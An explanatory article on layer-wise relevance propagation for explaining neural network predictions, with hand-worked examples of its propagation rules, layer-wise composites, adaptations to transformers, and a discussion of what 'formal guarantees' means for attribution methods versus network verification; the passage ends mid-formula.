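# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the formal guarantees claimed for explanation methods

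## Explaining one prediction, and what a guarantee can mean

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the number the network outputs for one input, such as a photograph, and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Software usually displays the relevances as a heatmap, with warm colours for pixels that counted in favour of the prediction and cold colours for those that counted against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Other researchers have since adapted it to many kinds of model. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), for example, applies it to large language models.

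LRP is an attribution method, which means it gives each input feature a number for its part in one prediction. Several attribution methods come with theorems that their designers call guarantees. In hardware and software verification, the same word means a proof that a system meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A reader who sees "formal guarantees" in a paper about attribution methods therefore needs to know which theorem the writer means and what it is about.

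### Neurons, scores and slopes

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input features, such as the brightness of each pixel, and every later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it. Training sets the weights and biases, after which the network is a fixed mathematical function, f, from inputs to outputs.

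A classifier computes one number per class, called the output score or logit. A final formula usually converts these scores into probabilities, but attribution methods mostly explain the score itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), follows the same convention. The 2015 paper has the simplest set-up, a single score that is positive if the classifier detects the object in the picture and negative if it does not.

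A network small enough to work by hand has two input features, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons without biases, and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- f = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the neuron h₁ outputs 3, h₂ outputs 0, and the score is 3. The classifier predicts that the object is present.

The gradient of the score f lists its slope for each feature, which is how fast f rises when that feature alone increases slightly. Near this input, h₂ stays at zero, so f = 2x₁ − x₂ and the slopes are 2 and −1. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way. Its input space divides into connected sets called linear regions. The whole network behaves as one linear function on each region, and the slopes change only at the borders between regions.

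### How much did each feature contribute?

An attribution method tries to explain a single prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines it as any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one number per feature. The definition is deliberately loose and includes even a method that always returns zeros. The further conditions that people put on the numbers separate good methods from useless ones.

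The gradient's slopes describe how the score would change if the input changed, but the question concerns the score the network actually gave. If 10 is added to the output of the small network, its score rises from 3 to 13 while both slopes stay the same. Bach and colleagues objected to the gradient-based maps of their day because a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. They added that the gradient may point toward a nearby peak of the score, when the interesting comparison is with the closest input on which the classifier would be undecided. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) distinguishes LRP, which redistributes the prediction itself, from methods that send local sensitivities backward.

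One can still build an attribution from slopes. The method known as gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature. In the small network, this gives 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. These add up to the score of 3, and their signs are sensible, since raising x₂ lowers the score.

A feature's contribution also has to be measured relative to something. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this by applying Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along a straight line from a chosen reference input to the actual one, to the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature receives one half. With (1, 0), x₁ receives nothing and x₂ receives everything, because only x₂ differs between the reference and the input. Neither result is wrong. For classifiers, Bach and colleagues chose to measure contributions relative to maximal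 uncertainty, meaning inputs where the score is zero.

### Berlin, 2015

The LRP paper appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE* in July 2015. Most of its authors worked in Berlin, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, the Technical University and the Charité hospital. The paper covered neural networks and an older family of image classifiers, bag-of-words models, which count typical local patterns in a picture. A classifier that only outputs yes or no is a black box, and the heatmaps were meant to let a human expert "verify the validity of the classification decision".

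"Verify" has its everyday sense here, meaning that a person looks at the picture and judges. One of the paper's examples is a heatmap for a photograph of a tabby cat, computed for a network that others had trained to recognise 1,000 categories. Relevance fell on the cat's fur and also on the road surface under the cat, which had a similar colour and texture. In another example, a bag-of-words classifier seemed to use the blue sky to recognise aeroplanes. Such heatmaps give a person grounds to suspect that the classifier responds to texture or background, and to test it on other pictures. However, each suspicion concerns one image and is only as reliable as the heatmap.

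Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a constraint called conservation, rather than by a single formula. The total relevance must stay the same from each layer to the next, so that the relevances of the input features sum to the output score. Many propagation rules, the formulas that divide a neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it, satisfy this constraint, and Bach and colleagues stated that it guarantees neither a unique nor a meaningful answer. Their counterexample divides the score of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. In the small network, which is linear around the input (2, 1), this method gives 2.4 to x₁ and 0.6 to x₂. These sum to the output score of 3, so relevance is conserved, but x₂ appears as evidence for the object even though it lowered the score.

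The paper's closing discussion left open whether dividing relevance in proportion to weighted activations had an analytic justification, and how to judge the quality of a heatmap beyond looking at it. A theorem might settle the first question, but it is much less obvious that one could settle the second.

### Three uses of the word guarantee

In this field, a "guarantee" may mean a property that the scores have by construction, a theorem that derives or singles out a method, or a proof about the behaviour of one network.

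Conservation is the standard example of a property that holds by construction. If a rule makes every neuron pass on exactly the relevance it received, the relevances of the pixels must add up to the output score, and anyone can derive this from the formulas without running an experiment. Sarpong and Commey describe claims of this type as theorems about the method, as opposed to hypotheses about a particular dataset. Such claims are very general. The relevances add up correctly for every network to which the rule applies, whether its weights are trained or random, so users can't use the sum to judge whether a particular heatmap reflects what the network relied on.

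A theorem that singles out a method starts from a list of requirements and proves that only one method meets them all. The best-known example is a game theory result that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953. Once we fix what the model outputs when some features are absent, exactly one way of dividing the output among the features satisfies four conditions. The shares must sum to the total, interchangeable features must receive equal shares, a feature that never changes the output must receive zero, and the shares for a combination of two functions must combine in the same way. Shapley's solution adds the features in every possible order and averages the change in output that each one brings. If "absent" means "set to zero", the small network's score of 3 splits into 4.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. Gradient × input gave 4 and −1. Both pairs sum to 3, so both satisfy conservation, but only the first meets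 all four of Shapley's conditions. Under another definition of "absent", such as "set to the average value", the same theorem may give different shares.

LRP has results of this type too. Fraunhofer HHI's page on the method, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, traces its theoretical justification to Taylor decomposition, which approximates a function near a chosen point using its slopes there. A more recent derivation, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), starts from a reference flow, a pattern of backward steps through the network that depends on its forward activations. Relevance propagation is then the only flow that conserves relevance and has zero relative entropy to the reference, which means that it matches the reference exactly. In this account, choosing a propagation rule amounts to choosing a reference. This clarifies what is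 being chosen, but the theorem does not establish that a given choice suits a given network.

Formal verification supplies the remaining kind of guarantee, a proof that a particular network has a stated property for all inputs in a set. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a specification consists of a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs, and the task is to decide whether every input that meets the first leads to an output that meets the second. For the small network, this can be proved by hand. If both features vary by up to 0.5 around the input (2, 1), then x₁ is at least 1.5 and x₂ is at most 1.5, so x₂ − x₁ is never positive and h₂ stays at zero. The score is then 2x₁ − x₂, which cannot fall below 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5. The classifier therefore reports the object as present for every input in that square. If the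 features can vary by 1 instead, the claim is false, because the input (1, 2) gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and a score of −2.

This argument uses no attribution, and no attribution could replace it. The attributions 4 and −1 are the same for the small square, where the prediction is safe, and the larger one, where it is not. The proof cannot replace the attributions either, since it does not show which feature mattered more to the score of 3.

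This difference explains some apparently contradictory statements. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that deep-learning systems largely lack formal guarantees on their behaviour. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) says that popular heuristic explanations, such as simplified stand-ins for a model, have no formal guarantees of any type. That may puzzle a reader who has just seen a uniqueness theorem for an attribution method. Both papers come from the verification tradition, where a formal guarantee means a proof about what a network does across a range of inputs. Some researchers now use verifiers to obtain explanations that carry such proofs, work that *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls formal explainable AI.

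The word "complete" also has two meanings. In the attribution literature, a method is complete if its scores sum to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at a reference input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as complete if it proves every true property of the class it handles, and sound if every property it declares proved is true. A complete verifier can still leave a true property unproved if it runs out of time. Since completeness in the attribution sense is an equation about the method's own scores, "conservation" is the safer name for it.

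### Proofs on paper and proofs checked by machine

Most theorems about attribution exist as proofs on paper, which readers may misread. For a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Machine checking makes an argument more reliable but doesn't change its subject, so a machine-checked proof of conservation would still be about sums of relevance scores.

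*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. While translating the theory into Lean, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads found two contradictions in their own assumptions that informal review had missed. One assumption held that, in any collection of trained models, correlated features take the leading role equally often. This is false for a collection that repeats a single model, so the assumptions led to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. They repaired the theory by making the balance an explicit condition.

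The finished version contains 305 machine-checked theorems and lemmas. The central impossibility result requires only that equally good models can rank the correlated features in opposite orders, but other results rely on some or all of 16 axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. One axiom is that the ratio of a feature's importance to how often a model uses it is the same constant in all models. When the authors measured that ratio on real models, its standard deviation was 35 to 66 percent of its mean. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but whether the axioms describe real models has to be tested empirically.

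A verifier's verdict can also be wrong, because the verifier is itself a complicated program. In the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If one tool declares a property proved and another declares it violated, the organisers ask for the input that violates it and run the network on that input. A bare "proved" is harder to check. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) built *TorchLean* partly for this reason. It lets Lean check the certificates that outside verifiers produce against a definition of the network written in Lean. They also warn that engineers usually verify an exported copy of a network, and a correct proof about the copy may not hold for the program that actually runs. Checking inside a proof assistant does not close this gap by itself.

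## How relevance is passed back through a network

LRP goes through a network twice. The first pass is the ordinary forward one, which computes the prediction and stores the output of every neuron. The second runs from the output back to the input features and uses the stored values to divide up the score. The backward pass has four steps:

1. Pick the output score to explain and make it the relevance of that output neuron. All other output neurons start with zero.
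2. Split the relevance of each neuron in the layer among the neurons that feed it. Bach and colleagues call each of these amounts a message.
3. Add up the messages that each lower neuron receives. The total is its relevance.
4. Repeat with the next layer down until the messages reach the input features.

The propagation rule enters at step 2. Almost everything that distinguishes one version of LRP from another is in that step.

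Step 1 involves a choice, because a classifier has one score per class. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), a guide to programming LRP, uses a photograph of a castle and VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 1,000 categories. The network's highest score is 11.0, for "castle", but "church" gets 9.5 and "street sign" gets 7.1. Montavon starts the backward pass from the castle score alone. In the resulting heatmap, the outline of the castle counts in favour of "castle", while a traffic sign and part of a roof count against it. Starting from the street-sign score could instead give the traffic sign positive relevance. For a picture that the network got wrong, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest starting from the score of the correct class, to find what evidence supported that class.

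The activation function needs no separate rule. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, and the rules divide it using the neuron's weighted inputs. A neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so under the basic rule it receives no relevance to pass on.

### The basic rule, worked by hand

The simplest rule, LRP-0, splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it. Let aⱼ be the output of neuron j, and let wⱼₖ be the weight with which it feeds neuron k in the next layer up. Its contribution to k is zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ. The total zₖ is the sum of all contributions to k, plus the bias of k. If k has relevance Rₖ, then

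message from k to j = (zⱼₖ / zₖ) × Rₖ

and the relevance Rⱼ is the sum of the messages that j receives from all the neurons it feeds.

In the small network of the previous section, one of the two neurons was switched off, which left little to divide. Here is one with three features, in which both hidden neurons are active:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + x₃)
- y = 2h₁ − h₂

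The network has no biases, and a positive y means "yes". For the input x = (1, 1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 3, so the answer is "yes".

The output neuron starts with relevance 3. Its total is the sum of 2 × 2 = 4 from h₁ and −1 × 1 = −1 from h₂. LRP-0 therefore gives h₁ a relevance of (4/3) × 3 = 4 and h₂ a relevance of (−1/3) × 3 = −1.

The next step divides the relevance of h₁, which is 4, among the features in proportion to their contributions to h₁. Those contributions were 2, 1 and −1, which total 2, so x₁ receives (2/2) × 4 = 4, x₂ receives (1/2) × 4 = 2, and x₃ receives (−1/2) × 4 = −2. For h₂ the contributions were −1, 1 and 1, which total 1. The relevance of h₂ is −1, so x₁ receives 1, and x₂ and x₃ receive −1 each.

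| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from h₁ | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Message from h₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Relevance | 5 | 1 | −3 |

The three relevances add up to 3, the output score. Their signs depend on how each feature affects the score through the two neurons. The feature x₁ lowers h₂, and h₂ lowers the score for "yes", so the message from h₂ to x₁ is positive. The feature x₃ lowers the score through both neurons. The two messages to x₂ partly cancel.

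The heatmap (5, 1, −3) can also be derived more quickly. Near this input, y = 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃, so gradient × input gives the same three numbers. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that LRP-0 coincides with gradient × input whenever a ReLU network uses it in every layer. LRP can therefore do more than gradient × input in these networks only if at least some layers use other rules.

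In deep networks, the slopes can change abruptly between neighbouring linear regions, an effect researchers call gradient shattering, and a heatmap built from such slopes looks like noise. Within a single neuron, the problem comes from dividing by the neuron's total, zₖ. If a neuron has positive contributions of 10 and negative contributions of −9.9, its total is 0.1. LRP-0 then sends 100 times the neuron's relevance to the positive side and −99 times to the negative side. These still add up to the neuron's relevance, as conservation requires, but the individual messages are huge. Bach and colleagues observed that they have no upper limit as the total approaches zero.

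### Damping weak neurons

Bach and colleagues' first remedy was to add a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zₖ so that it always moves the total away from zero:

message from k to j = zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) × Rₖ

For the neuron with a total of 0.1, setting ε = 0.1 doubles the denominator and halves every message. For a neuron with a total of 10, the same ε reduces each message by only 1 percent. LRP-ε therefore removes relevance mainly from neurons whose inputs were weak or nearly cancelled each other.

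The relevance that ε removes is not passed to any input. In the example network, setting ε = 1 in both layers gives (2.375, 0.625, −1.375), which sums to 1.625 instead of 3. An ε of 1 is very large compared with totals of 3, 2 and 1. Samek and colleagues use 0.001 in one experiment, and Montavon bases ε on the typical size of the totals in a layer. A much larger ε absorbs all the relevance and leaves an empty heatmap. Biases can also absorb relevance, because they are part of zₖ but belong to no input. A later section gives the exact conditions under which the sum is preserved.

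### Favouring positive contributions

The other remedy treats positive and negative contributions differently. LRP-γ, which Montavon and several co-authors proposed in a 2019 overview chapter, increases the positive weights and then proceeds as LRP-0 does. It replaces each weight wⱼₖ with wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺, where wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Setting γ = 0 gives LRP-0, and setting γ = 1 doubles the positive weights.

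*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* has a formula for how much this helps. Let c be the size of a neuron's negative contributions divided by the size of its positive ones. For an active neuron without a bias, c is less than 1. If we ignore the signs of its messages and add up their sizes, *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) shows that the result is

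1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

times the relevance that the neuron received. For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9, c is 0.99. Under LRP-0 its messages add up to 199 times its relevance. With γ = 0.25 the factor drops to about 8.6. The messages still sum to the neuron's relevance once the signs are restored, so LRP-γ calms the heatmap without losing any of the score. These factors can multiply from layer to layer, which makes the damping more important in a deep network than in a shallow one.

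An older rule from the 2015 paper, LRP-αβ, separates the two kinds of contribution completely. It divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones:

message from k to j = (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻) × Rₖ

Here zⱼₖ⁺ and zⱼₖ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the contribution, and zₖ⁺ and zₖ⁻ are their totals. The user picks α and β so that α − β = 1, which keeps the overall amount the same. (Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1. Their β is the negative of this one, and some later papers follow them.)

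Two settings are common. With α = 2 and β = 1, negative evidence stays visible, but the numbers can grow quickly. The example network's heatmap becomes (11, 1, −9), which still sums to 3. A neuron with both kinds of input sends out messages three times the size of the relevance it received, and the network has two layers of such neurons. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative part disappears. As long as the inputs to a layer are not negative, which is always true after a ReLU, this is the same as the z⁺ rule:

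message from k to j = aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / (sum of all aⱼwⱼₖ⁺) × Rₖ

In the example, the only positive contribution to y is the 4 from h₁, so the z⁺ rule gives h₁ all the relevance, 3, and h₂ none. The only positive contributions to h₁ are 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, which total 3. So x₁ receives (2/3) × 3 = 2, x₂ receives (1/3) × 3 = 1, and x₃ receives zero. These are the final values because h₂ has no relevance to pass on.

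The table has the results of the four rules, each applied in both layers, with the γ values rounded.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2.375 | 0.625 | −1.375 | 1.625 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.89 | 1.09 | −0.97 | 3 |
| z⁺ (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

All four rules rank x₁ first by size of relevance. LRP-0 and LRP-ε rank x₃ second, while LRP-γ and z⁺ rank x₂ second. For x₁ and x₃, the LRP-γ values lie between those of LRP-0 and z⁺. In general, LRP-γ approaches z⁺ as γ grows.

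The z⁺ rule assigns x₃ zero relevance even though the score depends on it. If x₃ rises from 1 to 2, then h₁ falls to 1, h₂ rises to 2, and the score drops from 3 to 0. If x₃ falls to 0, the score doubles to 6. The z⁺ rule distributes the score among the features that raised it, so a feature that only lowered it gets the same zero as a feature that the network never uses.

### Rules for the input layer

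LRP-γ and LRP-αβ assume that the inputs to a layer are positive or zero. Programmers usually shift and rescale pixel values so that some are negative, which violates this assumption. Zero is also an awkward reference for a pixel because, if black has the value 0, LRP-0 gives every black pixel zero relevance, even where the blackness was informative.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proposed two rules for the first layer, which they derived from Taylor expansions. One is the w² rule, meant for features that can take any real value. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

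message from k to j = wⱼₖ² / (sum of all squared weights into k) × Rₖ

Suppose the z⁺ rule, applied to the upper layer of the example network, gives h₁ a relevance of 3 and h₂ none. The squared weights into h₁ are 4, 1 and 1, so the features receive proportional shares of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The feature values affect these amounts only through the relevance that reached h₁.

The other, which the paper calls the zᴮ rule, is for features with a known range, such as pixels. If lⱼ and uⱼ are the lowest and highest values that feature j can take, the rule replaces the contribution xⱼwⱼₖ with

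xⱼwⱼₖ − lⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − uⱼwⱼₖ⁻

where wⱼₖ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. This looks more complicated than it is. For a positive weight, the expression equals the weight times the distance of xⱼ from its lowest value. For a negative weight, it equals the size of the weight times the distance of xⱼ from its highest value. Each pixel gets credit for how far it is from the value that would have hurt the neuron most.

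If the features in the example range from 0 to 2 and h₁ again has a relevance of 3, the three terms are 2 × 1, 1 × 1 and 1 × (2 − 1). They total 4, so the features receive 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The feature x₃ now has positive relevance because it is 1 but could have been 2. If the range is 0 to 1, with the same network and input, x₃ is already at the value that lowers h₁ most, so it receives nothing and the heatmap is (2, 1, 0).

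The effect is visible in Montavon's heatmaps for handwritten digits, where black is −1 and white is +1. Two horizontal bars of empty background beside a 3 get positive relevance. Ink there would probably turn the 3 into an 8, so the absence of ink is evidence for a 3.

Montavon and colleagues compared the w² and zᴮ rules on a network trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 in images with a distracting digit from 4 to 9 beside it. The w² heatmaps were blurred and did not line up perfectly with the strokes, as expected from a rule that ignores the pixel values. The zᴮ heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the digit fully and lined up well with it.

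### Four lines of code and one backward pass

LRP sounds like a lot of bookkeeping, with a message for every connection. In practice no program has to store the messages. Montavon's tutorial computes each layer in four steps:

1. Run the layer forward with the modified weights to get the totals zₖ, including any ε.
2. Divide each relevance by its total: sₖ = Rₖ / zₖ.
3. Send these ratios backward through the weights: cⱼ = sum over k of wⱼₖsₖ.
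4. Multiply by the stored activation: Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ.

In the lower layer of the example under LRP-0, dividing the relevances 4 and −1 by the totals 2 and 1 gives ratios of 2 and −1. Step 3 then gives 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −3 for x₃. Since every feature is 1, step 4 leaves these values unchanged at (5, 1, −3).

Step 3 is the same calculation that deep-learning software uses to compute gradients during training. Montavon can therefore call the standard gradient function at each layer and reuse the existing code for convolutions and other complicated layers. The zᴮ rule works the same way, with extra copies of the first layer for the lower and upper bounds.

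Producing a heatmap therefore takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Samek and colleagues report that software for graphics processors can produce hundreds of explanations per second. Occlusion, a simple alternative, blanks out one feature at a time and runs the network again to see how the prediction changes. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so occluding them one at a time would take 50,176 forward passes, and each pass through VGG-16 requires 15.5 billion multiplications and additions. Samek and colleagues left occlusion heatmaps out of their experiment because of the computation required. However, LRP needs one backward pass for each score the user wants explained. It also needs access to the weights and activations, whereas occlusion works on any model that can be run.

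### Combining rules by layer

Early applications, including those in the 2015 paper, used one rule throughout the network. Researchers then began to use different rules in different layers, mostly because the heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues call such a combination a composite and describe a typical one for image classifiers. These networks begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes inputs from a small patch of the layer below, with the same weights used for every patch. They end with a few fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes inputs from the whole layer below. The composite uses LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, LRP-αβ with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and a special rule at the input. The input rule may be the zᴮ rule or a "flat" rule, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, giving a coarser heatmap.

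Samek and colleagues give reasons for this order. Close to the output, the remaining calculation is simple and the gradient is still informative, so LRP-0 can follow the gradient closely and include negative evidence. A little further down, LRP-ε removes the weak neurons that would add noise. In the lower convolutional layers, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt because its effect passes through many later neurons. A rule that favours positive contributions instead assigns relevance to groups of neighbouring pixels. The input layer needs a rule that accounts for the range of pixel values.

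A uniform z⁺ rule can also fail to distinguish between classes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explained VGG-16's scores for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" on a picture that contains both animals. With the z⁺ rule (α = 1) in every layer, the two heatmaps marked largely the same areas, because the rule favours strongly active neurons and those are much the same for both classes. LRP-0 in every layer did not separate the animals either, and its heatmaps were full of fine-grained noise. The composite put relevance on the dog for one score and on the cat for the other. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also point out that LRP-αβ can reverse every sign in a heatmap if it starts from a negative output score, which is another argument against using it in the layers nearest the output.

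Kohlbrenner and colleagues went beyond visual inspection by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, many containing several kinds of object, and the deeper VGG-16 on 50,000 images from ImageNet, each labelled with one class. The composite in the table uses α = 2 and the flat rule at the input. The last row gives the score of a heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the image.

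| Rules | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 53% | 71% |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 48% | 63% |
| α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 40% | 70% |
| Even spread | 32% | 55% |

Of the two uniform rules, LRP-0 does better on CaffeNet and α = 1 does better on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the first result to pictures with objects of several classes, where LRP-αβ marks every object regardless of class, and the second to the depth of VGG-16, which makes the gradients shatter. The composite leads in both columns, and its narrow lead on ImageNet is clearer for small objects. When the object's box covered at most a quarter of the picture, the composite placed 40 percent of its positive relevance inside the box, against 31 percent for α = 1 and 24 percent for LRP-0.

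This test assumes that the networks base their decisions on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour, and the class score fell more when the object was covered. This supports the assumption on average, but it may still fail for a single picture, in which case the better heatmap scores worse. For example, if a classifier recognises aeroplanes by the blue sky, like the one in the 2015 paper, its heatmap should show relevance outside the box.

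Composites have since become common, but they don't all combine the same rules. Montavon's settings for VGG-16 are LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, LRP-ε in the upper convolutional layers, LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 in the lower ones, and zᴮ at the pixels. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses heatmaps to look for classifiers that rely on accidental cues, applies LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and zᴮ at the input. In geoscience, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) considers the composite of LRP-0 and LRP-αβ as a suggested "best practice".

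Methods differ even in how they pass relevance back through a max-pooling layer, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Samek and colleagues describe a scheme that sends all the relevance to that largest value. Montavon instead treats the layer as if it had taken the average, which spreads the relevance over the patch.

The recommended composite may be the wrong choice for other networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Samek and colleagues mention a text classifier for which LRP-ε worked well. To explain a network that answers questions about pictures, they use α = 1, β = 0 in every layer of its image-processing part, because it had performed better than a composite of LRP-αβ and LRP-ε in earlier measurements.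 They suggest the same uniform rule as a first try on any unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no parameter to tune.

*MambaLRP* (2024) adapts LRP to Mamba models, a family of networks for processing sequences. It tests all eight ways of assigning LRP-0 or LRP-γ to three types of layer in Vision Mamba, a version for images. Using LRP-γ in the convolutional layers only gives the best score, 4.715. Using LRP-0 everywhere scores nearly as well, at 4.684. Using LRP-γ everywhere scores worst, at 4.196, so a rule that helps in one type of layer can evidently do harm in another.

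The user therefore has to choose, and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies this as the main problem with the modified rules, because their parameters, or the mixture of rules, need adjusting for each dataset. Samek and colleagues see this freedom as useful, provided that the user has an objective measure of explanation quality to tune against. Recent work mostly takes this approach. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares LRP-ε, z⁺, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ on one fixed model and the same test graphs, so any difference between the explanations must come from the rule. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the rules' parameters and keeps the settings that score best on chosen quality measures. The algorithm can give every layer its own value. The user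 must still decide which measures to maximise, and a different measure may favour a different heatmap of the same prediction.

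## Relevance propagation in transformers

Every rule in the previous section divides the relevance of a neuron that computes a weighted sum. Much of the computation in transformers, the networks behind most large language models, uses other operations. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In an attention layer, the network multiplies a token's query vector by the key vectors of the tokens it can draw on, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The layer's output for that token is the sum of those tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight.

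### Where weighted sums end

In a weighted sum, the weights are fixed after training, so each input has a clear contribution. Attention, however, multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the text. Gradient × input counts such a product twice. For 3 × 4 = 12, the gradients are 4 and 3, so each factor is assigned 12 and the total is 24.

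Softmax exponentiates each attention score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so raising one score lowers every other weight. The scores therefore don't make separate contributions among which relevance could be divided. Softmax also gives nonzero outputs when all N scores are zero, since each attention weight is then 1/N.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a vector within a stable range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged, so gradient × input passes almost no relevance, in total, back through the layer. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that the fraction that gets through is ε / (variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 10⁻⁶, this fraction is about one millionth.

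An attention layer with two tokens, and single numbers in place of vectors, shows the problem with products and softmax together. Suppose the query is 1, the keys are 2 and 0, and the values are also 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × 0 = 1.762. Gradient × input gives 1.762 to the first value, 0.42 to the query and 0.42 to the first key. These add up to 2.60, which exceeds the output by 0.84, twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights. Ali and colleagues derived the same expression for attention layers with centred inputs. The covariance is rarely zero, because the network computes both scores and values from the same tokens.

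### Holding the attention weights constant

Their solution is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the values, and LRP-0 applies. In the small example, the first value receives all the relevance, 1.762, and the query and keys receive none. A programmer only has to block gradients through the constant parts and then run gradient × input.

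Ali and colleagues checked whether the relevances added up to the output score. The sums differed slightly from the score, probably because biases absorbed some relevance, but they were much closer to it than the sums from gradient × input. On one model for handwritten digits, the gradient × input sums were almost anticorrelated with the score.

They also replaced all the tokens in a text with placeholders and restored them one by one, the most relevant first. If the relevances are faithful, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the area grew from 0.847 with gradient × input to 0.908 with both changes. Most of the gain came from treating the normalisation factor as constant, which alone gave 0.907. Treating only the attention weights as constant gave 0.855, and did slightly worse than gradient × input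 on IMDB, another set of reviews.

Treating attention weights as constants also limits what the explanation covers. The relevances show what a token contributed once the network attended to it, but not why the network attended to it. A token that matters only because it directs attention to another token receives no relevance for that effect.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, lets relevance reach the queries and keys. When two quantities are multiplied, each receives half the relevance. In the small example, the first value gets 0.881 and the first attention weight gets 0.881. The softmax rule then passes relevance from the attention weights to the scores:

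Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

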